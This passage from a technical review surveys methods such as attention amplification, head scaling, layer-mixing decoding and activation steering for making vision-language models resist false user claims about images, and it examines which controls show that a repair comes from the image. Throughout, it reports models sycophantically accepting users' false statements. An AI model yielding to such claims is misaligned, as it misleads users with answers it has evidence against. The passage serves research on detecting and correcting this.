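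He and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly before anything was added to the prompt, which left 182 for Qwen3.5-9B. They then added a user's wrong claim, a passage altered to support a different answer, or both. The passage's answer counted as correct whenever it conflicted with the model's own. With SPAE, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user 6.0% of the time instead of 24.5%, and the passage 60.2% of the time instead of 50.5%. Applying the same operation to an equal number of random tokens worsened both rates, to 30.2% and 42.0%, so the effect depended on finding the right tokens.

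The model also kept its accuracy when the user endorsed the right answer. But it already had the right answer, so this test doesn't show whether SPAE preserves the ability to accept a correction. Amplifying image attention sharply reduced that ability in LLaVA-1.5.

The more the method suppressed the claim, the less often the model followed the user. With the other settings fixed, the model did so 14.6% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, 6.0% at 0.3 and 1.9% at 0. At zero, ordinary attention layers can't read the claim at all, so the run is very similar to a neutral one. A correct answer then mainly shows that the model answers correctly when nobody misleads it.

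SPAE could be adapted to photographs by treating the image tokens as the evidence. The amplification would then depend on the same assumption as in MM-SY.

### Scaling the output of selected heads

Raising attention changes where a head looks. Scaling a head's output instead strengthens whatever the head has already fetched. In Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, the researchers multiplied one head's output at the answer position by a constant:

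$$o' = \alpha o$$

Vankadaru and DuTell scaled only its deviation from the head's average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \gamma(o-\mu)$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ replaces the output with its average (mean ablation), $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and $\gamma = 3$ triples the deviation from the average. Unlike the simpler formula, this one does not scale the part of the output that is the same for every prompt.

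Both versions assume that the chosen heads still carry the image answer to the answer position in the misled run, but too weakly. If the false claim has redirected a head's attention from the banana to the word "brown", scaling up that head's output strengthens "brown".

Hua and colleagues studied images with false captions, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. The prompts did not present the caption as anyone's belief. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, they found an "image head" that favoured the image answer for either question, and a "router head" that favoured the source the question asked about. They selected both heads on one dataset, Pascal VOC, and multiplied each head's output by 10, one head at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy.

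| Dataset | Image questions: unchanged | Image head × 10 | Router head × 10 | Caption questions: unchanged | Image head × 10 | Router head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 86.0% | 55.0% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 86.6% | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| CUB-Color | 59.4% | 63.1% | 60.8% | 78.1% | 43.5% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 98.1% |
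| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 41.5% | 40.6% | 98.4% | 89.0% | 97.5% |

The image head improved answers about the image on all five datasets but worsened answers about the caption by as much as 34.6 points. The router head improved image answers almost as much and harmed caption answers far less. It might therefore help when a misled user asks about the image, if the model processes the user's claim like a caption.

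On the two CIFAR datasets, where the model was most often wrong about the image, it still gave the image answer less than half the time after scaling. Hua and colleagues report that on Pascal VOC, probes could recover the content of both the image and the caption from the activations. But Qwen2.5-VL already answered 91.7% of the image questions there correctly, so this is weak evidence about what the activations contained in its many failures on CIFAR.

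### How much can 20 heads recover?

Vankadaru and DuTell studied conflicts between an image and a model's prior. They used half of their pictures to select the 20 attention heads that contributed most directly to the image answer, then scaled those heads on the other half. At $\gamma = 3$, this restored the image answer for 12% to 33% of the pictures on which the model had answered from its prior, depending on which of nine models was tested. In eight of the nine, the selected heads did better than every set of random heads from the same layers. On ViLP, a second collection of odd pictures, they did so in only five.

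Scaling also turned 0.6% to 4.3% of image answers into prior-based ones on the original collection, and 3.0% to 12.3% on ViLP. These losses matter because the models were usually right to begin with. For example, if a model gives the image answer for 75 of 100 pictures, recovering 20% of the other 25 gains five answers, but losing 4% of the 75 removes three, for a net gain of two.

To limit the losses, the researchers scaled the heads only when the margin just past the crossing depth favoured the prior. At $\gamma = 2$ or 3, this changed the share of image answers by 0 to +7.0 points on the original collection and by −2.0 to +6.0 points on ViLP. Only Fuyu improved reliably on both. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, scaling lowered the margin by 12 logits on the ViLP pictures where the model had answered from its prior, so heads that support the image answer for one set of pictures can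 evidently reduce support for it in another.

Scaling the image heads could also strengthen a false sentence, because some of the same heads carry information from text. When Vankadaru and DuTell replaced each picture with a sentence stating what it showed, 6 to 10 of the 20 most important heads stayed the same in three LLaVA-type models, where one or two would be expected by chance. But removing the image heads reversed at most 2.8% of the answers based on the sentence, compared with 6.2% to 14.9% for removing the text heads. Scaling the image heads would therefore probably strengthen an image more than a contradicting sentence, though Vankadaru and DuTell never tested the two in the same prompt.

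### Mixing an earlier prediction into the final one

Li and colleagues, who tested false context passages like the one about the yellow banana, tried to recover an answer the model had already formed. Their method, Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD), relies on a stronger assumption than the others, namely that the image answer was the model's leading prediction in an intermediate layer and that later layers replaced it.

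For each word the model generates, CALRD uses the logit lens to compute a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every layer, then goes through four steps:

1. It finds the layer where the uncertainty of this distribution drops most sharply, typically 25% to 40% of the way through the model. This excludes the noisy early layers.
2. From there on, it finds the two neighbouring layers whose distributions differ most. The earlier one is the transition layer.
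3. It takes the most probable word at the transition layer, $w^*$. The anchor confidence $D$ is that word's probability there, and the retention $\rho$ is the share of this probability that remains in the final layer, capped at 1.
4. It sets a mixing weight $\lambda$ and combines the final logits $\phi_{\text{final}}$ with those of the transition layer, $\phi_{\text{trans}}$:

$$\lambda = D(1-\rho), \qquad \phi' = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trans}}$$

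The weight $\lambda$ is the probability the word lost. If the word's probability fell from $D$ to $p$, then $\rho = p/D$ and $\lambda = D - p$. If the probability didn't fall, the output stays the same.

The margins mix linearly because the logits do. The table shows two cases with invented probabilities, which are the same at the final layer but differ in how strongly "yellow" led at the transition layer.

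| Quantity (invented example) | Strong early lead | Weak early lead |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" and "brown", transition layer | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| "Yellow" and "brown", final layer | 0.07, 0.63 | 0.07, 0.63 |
| Anchor confidence | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Retention | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Mixing weight | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Margin, transition layer | +2.64 | +0.69 |
| Margin, final layer | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Margin after mixing | +0.85 | −1.24 |

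CALRD restores "yellow" only in the first case, even though "yellow" led at the transition layer in both.

The method does not check whether the earlier word came from the image, so it would also restore a "yellow" that came from the model's prior. If a passage corrected the model's misreading of a photograph, the method could restore that misreading.

To justify the method, Li and colleagues compared the average margin before and after the transition in LLaVA-1.6. It shifted towards the text in 85% of the cases where the model followed the false passage, and towards the image in 89% of those where it resisted. Part of this contrast follows from how they sorted the cases, because a model that follows the text must end with a negative margin and the "after" average includes the final layers. A margin that stays near zero and then turns negative counts as a shift towards the text even if the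 image answer never led. The average margin in the failures was positive through the early and middle layers, which is more direct support, but an average doesn't show how many cases followed that path.

The table shows accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark of 5,969 questions and on the part of the PhD benchmark that pairs yes/no questions with false text. The models always gave their most probable answer.

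| Model | Own benchmark, truthful text | False text | False text with CALRD | PhD, false text | PhD, false text with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 39.6% | 44.1% | 41.1% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7% | 36.2% | 41.9% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9% | 42.4% | 49.5% | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2% | 65.6% | 70.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 60.3% | 63.7% |

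The largest gain in any setting was 9.4 points, for InstructBLIP on PhD when it sampled each word at random from the more probable ones. Choosing the transition layer separately for each word also mattered. Fixing the layer three quarters of the way through LLaVA-1.6 gave about half the improvement of choosing it for each word, with an accuracy of 45.9% on the researchers' own benchmark. The full method adds only roughly 8% to the time per word in LLaVA-1.5.

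CALRD's improvement cannot all come from undoing the false text. In LLaVA-1.5, the false passage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with a truthful one, but CALRD raised accuracy under the false passage by 5.7 points. CALRD also raised LLaVA-1.6's score from 85.4 to 88.2 out of 100 on POPE, which tests whether models report absent objects and contains no misleading passages. Some of the gain under false text may therefore come from a general improvement in reading images.

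Most errors remained. On the researchers' own benchmark, the net gain was about 8% of Qwen3-VL's errors under false text and about 12% of LLaVA-1.6's. In many of the remaining cases, the image answer may never have led, or it may have led too weakly for the mixing weight to restore it.

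## Does the repaired answer come from the image or from a push to disagree?

Many tests of these interventions include only false user claims. If the questions are also yes-or-no, an intervention that makes the model reject whatever the user says will score perfectly without using the image.

Suppose a user makes 100 false claims about photographs, such as "the banana is brown" beside a yellow banana, and 100 true ones. The model has to say whether each claim is right. A model that agrees with everything gets none of the false claims right and all of the true ones. A pure push to disagree repairs all 100 answers to the false claims and ruins all 100 answers to the true ones. A test with only false claims would report an improvement from 0% to 100%, although the model still gets 100 of the 200 claims right. The same total holds on average for any rule that ignores the image. If the model says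 "no" with probability $p$ whatever the photograph shows, the expected number of right answers is

$$100p + 100(1-p) = 100$$

A push to disagree, if it is the right size, can still improve the answers of a model that has some visual evidence. Suppose the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" is the sum of a bias of +3 and evidence from the image, which is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. The margins are then +4 and +2, so the model answers "yes" to every claim. Subtracting 3 gives +1 and −1, which makes every answer right. Subtracting 6 gives −2 and −4, which makes every answer "no". The push of 3 added no visual information, but it removed a bias that had outweighed the evidence. High scores on both true and false claims therefore show that the answers depend on the image, but not that the intervention strengthened the visual evidence.

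### The habit of saying yes

VLMs do have a bias of this kind. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured it mainly in LLaVA-1.5, the model that accepted most of Thube's false statements. No user asserted a belief in their tests, so the conflict was between an image and the wording of a question or caption. Their benchmarks pair prompts that differ only slightly, with "yes" correct for one and "no" for the other.

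The researchers took all the attention that the last eight layers gave to the system tokens (everything before the image) and divided it between the image and the question. The table covers three benchmarks on which half of the right answers are "yes". The middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, assuming the model always answered "yes" or "no".

| Benchmark | "Yes" answers, before and after | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" | $d'$, before and after |
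|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 95.4%, 75.4% | 98.8%, 83.3% | 8.0%, 32.5% | 0.84, 0.51 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7%, 66.7% | 95.9%, 82.7% | 24.6%, 49.4% | 1.05, 0.93 |
| MME | 42.3%, 29.0% | 71.3%, 51.8% | 86.7%, 93.9% | 1.67, 1.59 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart, whatever its leaning towards "yes":

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is right, $F$ is the share when "no" is right, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the evidence follows normal curves of equal width, a constant push changes $H$ and $F$ but not $d'$.

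Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9% on Winoground and from 60.2% to 66.0% on NaturalBench, but $d'$ didn't rise on either. The intervention seems mostly to have made the model less willing to say "yes". That fits the result on MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. Chan and colleagues argue that the intervention helps on tasks that need fine detail and hurts on tasks where an overall impression is enough, but a shift towards "no" is a simpler explanation.

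Extra attention to the question helped more than extra attention to the image. On HallusionBench, another of the benchmarks, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 51.5% when the image received all the freed attention, and to 58.0% when the question did.

### Resisting users by ignoring them

A model can also withstand false claims by ignoring its user. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) found in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect. They paired yes/no questions about images with tentative user opinions, some right and some wrong, such as "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure". In other tests, the user disputed an answer the model had already given.

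They first fine-tuned two models on examples in which the user was misleading and the reply stuck to the truth. They then designed an alternative, reflective tuning, which trains the model to write out a description of the image, then a judgment of whether the user's comment is misleading or corrective, and then its answer. In the table, the sycophancy rate is the share of right answers that became wrong after the user gave a wrong opinion, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that became right after the user gave a right one.

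| Model | Training | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none added | 13.00% | 34.39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | reflective tuning | 3.47% | 28.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none added | 19.34% | 41.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | reflective tuning | 6.61% | 25.2% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the user's opinion hardly affected LLaVA-1.5's benchmark score, which stayed between 1,319 and 1,333. Before fine-tuning, it ranged from 952 to 1,867. The fine-tuned model also scored lower when the prompt contained no opinion, at 1,320 instead of 1,442.

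Whether ordinary fine-tuning helps depends on how often the model's first answer is right. Suppose the user disputes every first answer, and Qwen2-VL starts with 80 of 100 right. At the rates in the table, it ends with about 76 right answers without further training, 81 after ordinary fine-tuning and 83 after reflective tuning. If it starts with 50 right, the totals are about 61, 53 and 63 respectively, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves it with fewer right answers than no further training.

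The judging step accounts for much of the benefit of reflective tuning. When Pi and colleagues removed it and kept the description and the conclusion, the correction rate fell from 28.86% to 10.22%. Prompting the untrained model to follow the steps raised its sycophancy rate to 35.10%. Generating the extra text also increased the time for 1,200 questions from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 7 minutes 39 seconds.

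A model may accept more correct user opinions than incorrect ones without checking them against the image. It may be less confident in its wrong answers and therefore change them more easily.

Text-only experiments show the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four models to keep correct answers under pressure that came without evidence, then gave them reference notes that corrected their wrong answers. The training made models yield less often in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made them less responsive to the notes. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less often but used the notes about 50 points less often.

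The steering direction for yielding to pressure partly overlapped with the one for updating on evidence, so subtracting the pressure direction also subtracts some of the evidence direction. Making the two directions orthogonal before steering helped only modestly, and only in some models.

### What each control rules out

The most direct check is to test the model with true user claims. On questions the model answers correctly without a user claim, this reveals a push to contradict the user, but not a tendency to ignore the user, because the model's own answer is already right. Detecting that tendency requires true claims on questions the model otherwise gets wrong. Accuracy on neutral prompts can't replace either test, because those prompts contain no claim to contradict or ignore.

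*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* reports such a check on Llama-3-8B without images. Users stated opinions or facts and asked whether the model agreed. The opinions included pairs like "cats are better than dogs" and its reverse, and the model endorsed both. Steering against agreement reduced its agreement with such opinions by 89% and with true facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14%, from similar starting rates. With a plainer prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with true facts fell from 100% to 70%. Before steering, the model almost never agreed with the false versions of these facts, so a test with only those would have shown no damage.

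Questions with several possible answers make blind rejection less profitable. If the user names one wrong option out of $k$ and the push only rules that option out, a random choice among the rest is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k-1}$$

A model that rejects the user's wrong answer and picks at random from the remaining options would be right 100% of the time on a yes/no question, 33% with four options and 11% with ten. This calculation fails if the user denies the right answer instead of naming a wrong one, because a model that contradicts "it isn't yellow" will answer "yellow" however many colours there are. A model can also exceed these rates by using prior knowledge instead of the image. Once it has ruled out "brown" for a banana, it will probably say "yellow".

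Swapping the image while keeping the claim fixed addresses both problems. Suppose the user says "it's brown" about a yellow banana, a blue one and a brown one. If the model's answers come from the image, they will change with the photograph and agree with the user only about the brown banana. Neither a fixed habit of contradiction nor the prior can produce that pattern. NaturalBench applies the same principle by pairing each question with two photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell used it to test an answer direction and found that gains on one photograph came with similar losses on the other.

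Steering with a random direction of equal size, or patching an equal number of random heads, shows how much any disturbance would change the answer. This control matters most for yes/no questions about what is in a picture, since damaging the image tokens of a circle could be enough to turn "yes, there is a circle" into "no". But outperforming a random direction doesn't rule out a push to disagree. The direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* affected the two kinds of agreement differently, with a gap of 75 points compared with 7 for a random direction, yet it still reduced agreement with true statements.

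Patching needs a similar check on the donor runs. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* makes both answers equally common among these runs. A head that merely favours one answer then helps in half of them and hurts in the other half, so it doesn't stand out.

Held-out items guard against a different error, which is fitting the direction, layer or strength to quirks of the examples. Shapira and colleagues, working without images, used separate development questions to choose the layer and strength. They chose the pair that most increased the right answer's margin on prompts with a wrong suggestion. A push against suggestions would also score well on that criterion alone, and using separate questions doesn't fix this if the user is wrong in all of them.

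Finally, checks on unrelated abilities show whether the intervention has damaged the model in general, which matters because a model that can no longer process the prompt properly is also less likely to follow a false claim in it.

### A direction that failed on new questions

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* shows how easily a direction can look convincing without these precautions. Two text-only models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, answered trivia questions and then received one of four scripted objections. After the objection, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively, but a wrong answer with a right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

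The researchers looked for a direction in the activations just before the second reply that separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm. They compared cases within the same question so that the topic couldn't explain the difference. In a pilot with 52 cases, the direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to build it but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation, where 0.5 is chance. The first score was already suspicious because every layer scored about 0.7 to 0.8. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 cases, a difference of averages can separate almost any labelling, because each case has helped to form the average it is later compared with.

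In the full study, a direction had to pass two tests that the researchers set in advance. It had to score at least 0.70 on held-out questions, and it had to beat by two standard deviations the scores that the same procedure produced from randomly shuffled labels. As a positive control, the researchers looked for a direction that separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one.

| Model | Questions used to build the direction | Left-out questions | Threshold from shuffled labels | Positive control |
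|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.581 | 1.000 |

Both candidate directions failed the 0.70 requirement, and Llama's did no better than shuffled labels. The researchers had planned to intervene only on a direction that passed, so they ran no steering experiments. The result applies to one position in two very small models, and a usable direction might still exist in larger models or in individual attention heads.

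The control's perfect score is also a reason for caution about directions computed by subtracting neutral prompts from misleading ones, including the one for video models. These directions start from much the same contrast as the control, and a direction can capture that contrast perfectly without containing any information about whether the model will give in.

Scoring can also mislead. Searching replies for the right answer, rather than having a language model judge which answer they settled on, lowered the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. The search missed replies like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which give in but still contain the right answer, "Mars". An intervention that made replies mention both answers more often would therefore look like a repair if scored by searching.

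### Which controls did the main studies run?

The table shows which of these controls the main patching, steering and head-removal experiments on VLMs include. A dash means the control is absent or unconfirmed. Because several studies contain no user claims, the first control covers any case where the intervention works against a correct answer.

| Experiment | Claim or prior is right | More than two answers | Image swapped | Random comparison | Separate test items | Other abilities |
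|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thube, patching | – | – | – | Figures only for CLIP | – | – |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, patching and steering | – | Yes | Patching only | – | Steering only | – |
| *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removing heads | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Vankadaru and DuTell, scaling heads and injecting a direction | Photographs only | – | Photographs only | Random heads | Yes | – |
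| Eldagla and colleagues, steering | Yes | Yes | – | – | Probe only | – |
| Rudman and colleagues, removing heads | – | Yes | – | Random heads | – | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, steering on video | – | Partly | – | – | – | Two of three models |

None of these experiments is known to have tested an intervention on true user claims. Among the interventions on VLMs described so far, only the attention experiment on MM-SY did. In that experiment, LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of correct answers from users fell about as much as its acceptance of wrong ones. The test of self-guided attention steering by He and colleagues also included correct user claims, but it didn't use images.

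The 23% repair rate in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* is the result most open to the objection that the repair comes from a push to disagree, because every statement in the patching test was false. The paper warns that a fix might create an "oppositional bias" against valid statements, but this test couldn't have detected one.

Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice questions only partly rule out a push to disagree. In several of their scenarios, the user rejected or doubted the right option, so a model that simply contradicted the user would keep its right answer. Steering could have worked by making the model contradict the user or repeat its first answer.

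The blue strawberry result is harder to explain as a push to disagree. A push away from "red" could have produced many other colours, but the models answered "blue", the unusual colour in the picture, even though the question called for "red".

Rudman and colleagues make the best case that a repair under a user's false premise came from the image. Their models could choose among many numbers, removing random heads had little effect, and accuracy on the neutral question held up. But the experiments lack a control with a true premise, such as "Describe the three waterlilies" with a picture of three. If the selected heads only copy the number from the prompt, the models should still say "three" without them, because the picture supports it too. If removing the heads instead pushes the models away from the user's number, they should start to get the count wrong.

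## Does a restored answer show that the model had seen correctly all along?

Suppose a repair passes the controls for disagreement, so the restored answer really does depend on the photograph. Researchers sometimes infer more from such a repair: the model had seen correctly all along, and something kept the right answer from coming out. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who studied conflicts between an image and a model's prior, concluded that "VLMs already see well, but the challenge is acting on what they see". For a user who calls a yellow banana brown, the argument would go like this:

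1. After the false claim, the model answers "brown".
2. An intervention changes the run without adding information about this photograph.
3. The model now answers "yellow".
4. So the misled run already contained the banana's colour.
5. So the model had perceived the banana correctly.
6. So something suppressed "yellow".

The change from "brown" to "yellow" is an observation, but the assumption about the intervention and each of the three conclusions can still be wrong.

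### The intervention may supply the answer

The neutral run has already answered "yellow" about the same photograph, and a late patch at the answer position copies that answer into the patched run. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) calls this an "answer transplant" and tried to rule it out. Zhang collected errors on yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture, with no user claim in the prompt. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, the logit lens ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer. Zhang then patched in activations from a different question whose right answer was the opposite, so the patch could not copy in the answer being tested. Residual-stream patches corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at most 1 of 50 at any location in InternVL3-8B.

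This design prevents the patch from transplanting the correct answer, but it also leaves almost no chance of a repair. If the model wrongly says "yes", the donor has to be a question to which the model correctly said "yes". The patch therefore puts a "yes" state into a run that is already producing "yes", and overwrites any trace of "no" at that position. A repair rate near zero is weak evidence about whether that trace mattered.

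The lens result is doubtful too. "Yes" had led in a middle layer at least 95% of the time when the models wrongly said "no", but "no" had led less than 5% of the time when they wrongly said "yes". The middle layers apparently favoured "yes" in almost every error, whatever the picture showed. The 68.5% to 91.0% figures may therefore mostly reflect how often "yes" was the right answer.

When a question has more than two possible answers, an experimenter can use a fairer donor. To restore "yellow", they could patch in activations from a neutral run on a green car. Those activations might carry "green" or a general tendency to consult the image, but not "yellow". If the misled run then answered "yellow", the colour must have come from somewhere other than the donor.

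### Ranking the interventions

An intervention that is identical for every picture can't carry the content of a particular one. Without any help from the image, its accuracy has a ceiling:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_q P(q)\,\max_c P(c \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the text of the prompt, including the user's claim, and $c$ is a possible right answer. Without the image, a model does best by giving the most likely answer for each prompt. If ten colours are equally common and the user always names a wrong one, the highest accuracy it can reach is about 11%, but with ordinary photographs of bananas it is close to 100%. A patch from the neutral run does not have this limit, because the patch changes with the picture.

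The table orders the interventions from weakest to strongest by how well a repair supports the claim that the misled run already contained the answer.

| Intervention in the misled run | What it could add |
|---|---|
| A direction for one particular answer | The answer itself |
| A late patch at the answer position from the neutral run | The finished answer |
| A patch from the neutral run around the crossing depth | Part of the answer, or a tendency to consult the image |
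| A patch of early heads in which probes find neither answer | A different way of handling the prompt |
| One direction for all pictures, averaged over many answers | A shared tendency, including a push towards the prior |
| Stronger attention to the image, or scaled head outputs | Nothing new, though it can strengthen a prior |
| Removal of the same heads for every picture | Nothing about any picture, though the prior may fill the gap |

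By this standard, Rudman and colleagues' counting experiment is strong evidence, because removing the same heads restored different counts for different pictures. Chen and colleagues' text-only patching of four early heads is somewhat weaker evidence.

Steering along a fixed direction can still restore right answers that never depended on the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, again without false claims. On above/below questions the model scored 58.5%, although a probe could decode the right answer 94.1% of the time. Amplifying the model's activations along a "vertical" direction raised its score by 20.5 points. This gain looks like the release of hidden visual knowledge.

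The researchers then replaced every picture with a grey rectangle, and the same intervention still raised the model's score by 19.1 points, from 59.6% to about 79%. The starting score was about the same as with the original pictures. The final score was higher than the 69% the model would have got by always giving the more common answer, so the names of the objects must have helped it guess. On left/right questions, however, the grey rectangle lowered its score from 82.4% to 49.4%. Tests with real but unrelated pictures led to the same conclusion for both kinds of question, so the result wasn't caused by the blank input being unusual.

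Vankadaru and DuTell ran the blank-image control on three LLaVA models, using pictures that contradicted the prior. Nearly all the image-consistent answers disappeared when blank images replaced the pictures. An intervention that restores the answer in a misled run needs the same check, with the image blanked while the intervention is still in place.

### What had the misled run read from the photograph?

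When the photograph comes before the claim, its tokens are the same in the neutral and misled runs. So if the neutral answer depended on the photograph, the image tokens in the misled run must also contain the banana's colour. This follows whether or not the intervention restores the correct answer. Whether the model "perceived correctly" is worth debating only if the phrase means that later positions had taken up the colour despite the false claim.

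A model can also fail without being misled, and in those cases the image tokens may lack the necessary information. Veikherman and colleagues examined these ordinary errors, such as answering "green" for a red traffic light. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and trained a small classifier on how the right attribute ranked against the alternatives in each layer. Combined with a similar test for the object itself, the classifier found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

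A probe can miss evidence or find it by accident, so they also derived a lower bound on $\mu$, the true share of errors in which the evidence was present:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the original})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in a degraded copy})}$$

The degraded copies hide the evidence, for example by blurring the object. The bound assumes that the probe detects evidence no more often when it is truly absent than it does on these copies. The bound was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had detected evidence as where it hadn't.

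But the researchers told the probe where the object was, while the model has to find it. Zhaoning Zhang's *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) shows how much such help can matter. Qwen3-VL-8B had to match a squiggle in one picture to an identical squiggle in another. Comparing the model's activations at the marked locations gave the right match every time, and comparing the image encoder's output was almost as accurate. Because the matching squiggles had identical pixels, this near-perfect score mostly reflected the input. The model itself answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

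The hardest part of the argument is showing that, in the misled run, the model had already read the colour from the image tokens. Removing a head changes everything computed after it. The two most influential heads in the counting experiment were in the first layer, so removing them changed almost the whole computation. Although the model evidently counted the waterlilies in the repaired run, this doesn't show that it had counted them in the misled run.

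Removing a head in layer 28 leaves the first 27 layers unchanged from the misled run, but the remaining layers can still attend to the image tokens and may extract the colour from them for the first time. An experimenter can prevent this by replacing the image tokens with those of a grey picture from some layer onward. Any information about the photograph in the model's answer must then have reached other tokens before that layer.

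*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) used this replacement to find where a picture began to interfere with another task in Gemma-3-27B. The interference disappeared when the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, but not when it started at layer 25 or later. The relevant information had therefore reached the text positions somewhere between those layers. Nobody appears to have used this technique together with restoring an answer after a false user claim.

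### Unused information and suppressed answers

Even if the model read the colour in the misled run, that does not mean a component suppressed it. Suppression requires that the photograph had already made "yellow" the leading answer, and that removing some component would make the model answer "yellow".

The squiggle test is a good example of information that was present but unused. A probe at the answer position found the right match 64% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 41% of the time. Zhaoning Zhang erased the part of the activation that the probe had read, then in separate runs doubled and quadrupled it. None of these edits changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Pushing the activation at the same place strongly towards another answer letter switched only 2.8% to 3.8% of answers, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes, so the layer had some influence on the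 output, though not much. The simplest explanation is that later layers never used the signal the probe had found.

The same study also restored correct answers on a task where the model had no finished answer to suppress. The task was to match corresponding parts of two different objects of the same kind. The image tokens contained the necessary information, but hardly any of it reached the answer position. Training only the weights that determine where 16 to 32 attention heads attend raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. The training strengthened these heads' comparison of the two images, which had been too weak.

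An answer can also lose a competition without being suppressed. Vankadaru and DuTell modelled the choice between an image and a prior as a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{image answer})}{P(\text{prior answer})} = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture, $\pi$ is the strength of the prior measured without a picture, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Both $a$ and $b$ were reliably positive in ten of eleven models, and clarity and prior strength showed no detectable interaction. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between pictures, so the formula predicts individual answers poorly.

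Suppose a false claim works in the same additive way. The photograph adds 2 logits to "yellow" and the claim adds 3 to "brown", so "yellow" trails by 1. Removing the heads that carry the claim puts "yellow" ahead by 2, and the model answers "yellow" again. Those heads never changed the logit for "yellow", and "yellow" may never have been ahead of "brown" before they were removed.

The margin between "brown" and "yellow" changes in the same way whether "brown" is raised or "yellow" is lowered, but comparing "yellow" with an uninvolved colour such as "green" can separate the two cases. If the false claim only adds support for "brown", "yellow" should keep its lead over "green". If a component suppresses "yellow", that lead should shrink too. The distinction matters for the blue strawberry, where removing a few heads made the model answer with the colour in the picture. According to *Vision-Default,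 Prior-Override*, some of these heads wrote an answer directly into the answer position, so removing them may only have taken away support for "red".

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the visual encoding as "never suppressed" because the distance between activations for recoloured and original pictures kept growing up to the last layer. This is also weak evidence, since activation differences often grow with depth for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the raw length of their concept directions grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B.

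A model can also use visual information in the wrong way. In an experiment by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31.4% on front/back questions with the pictures and 45.1% with grey rectangles instead. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. The model must have been detecting something in the pictures and mapping it to the opposite answer. An intervention that reversed this mapping would restore many right answers, although the model had neither missed the evidence nor suppressed an answer based on it.

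### Repairs by routes the model does not normally use

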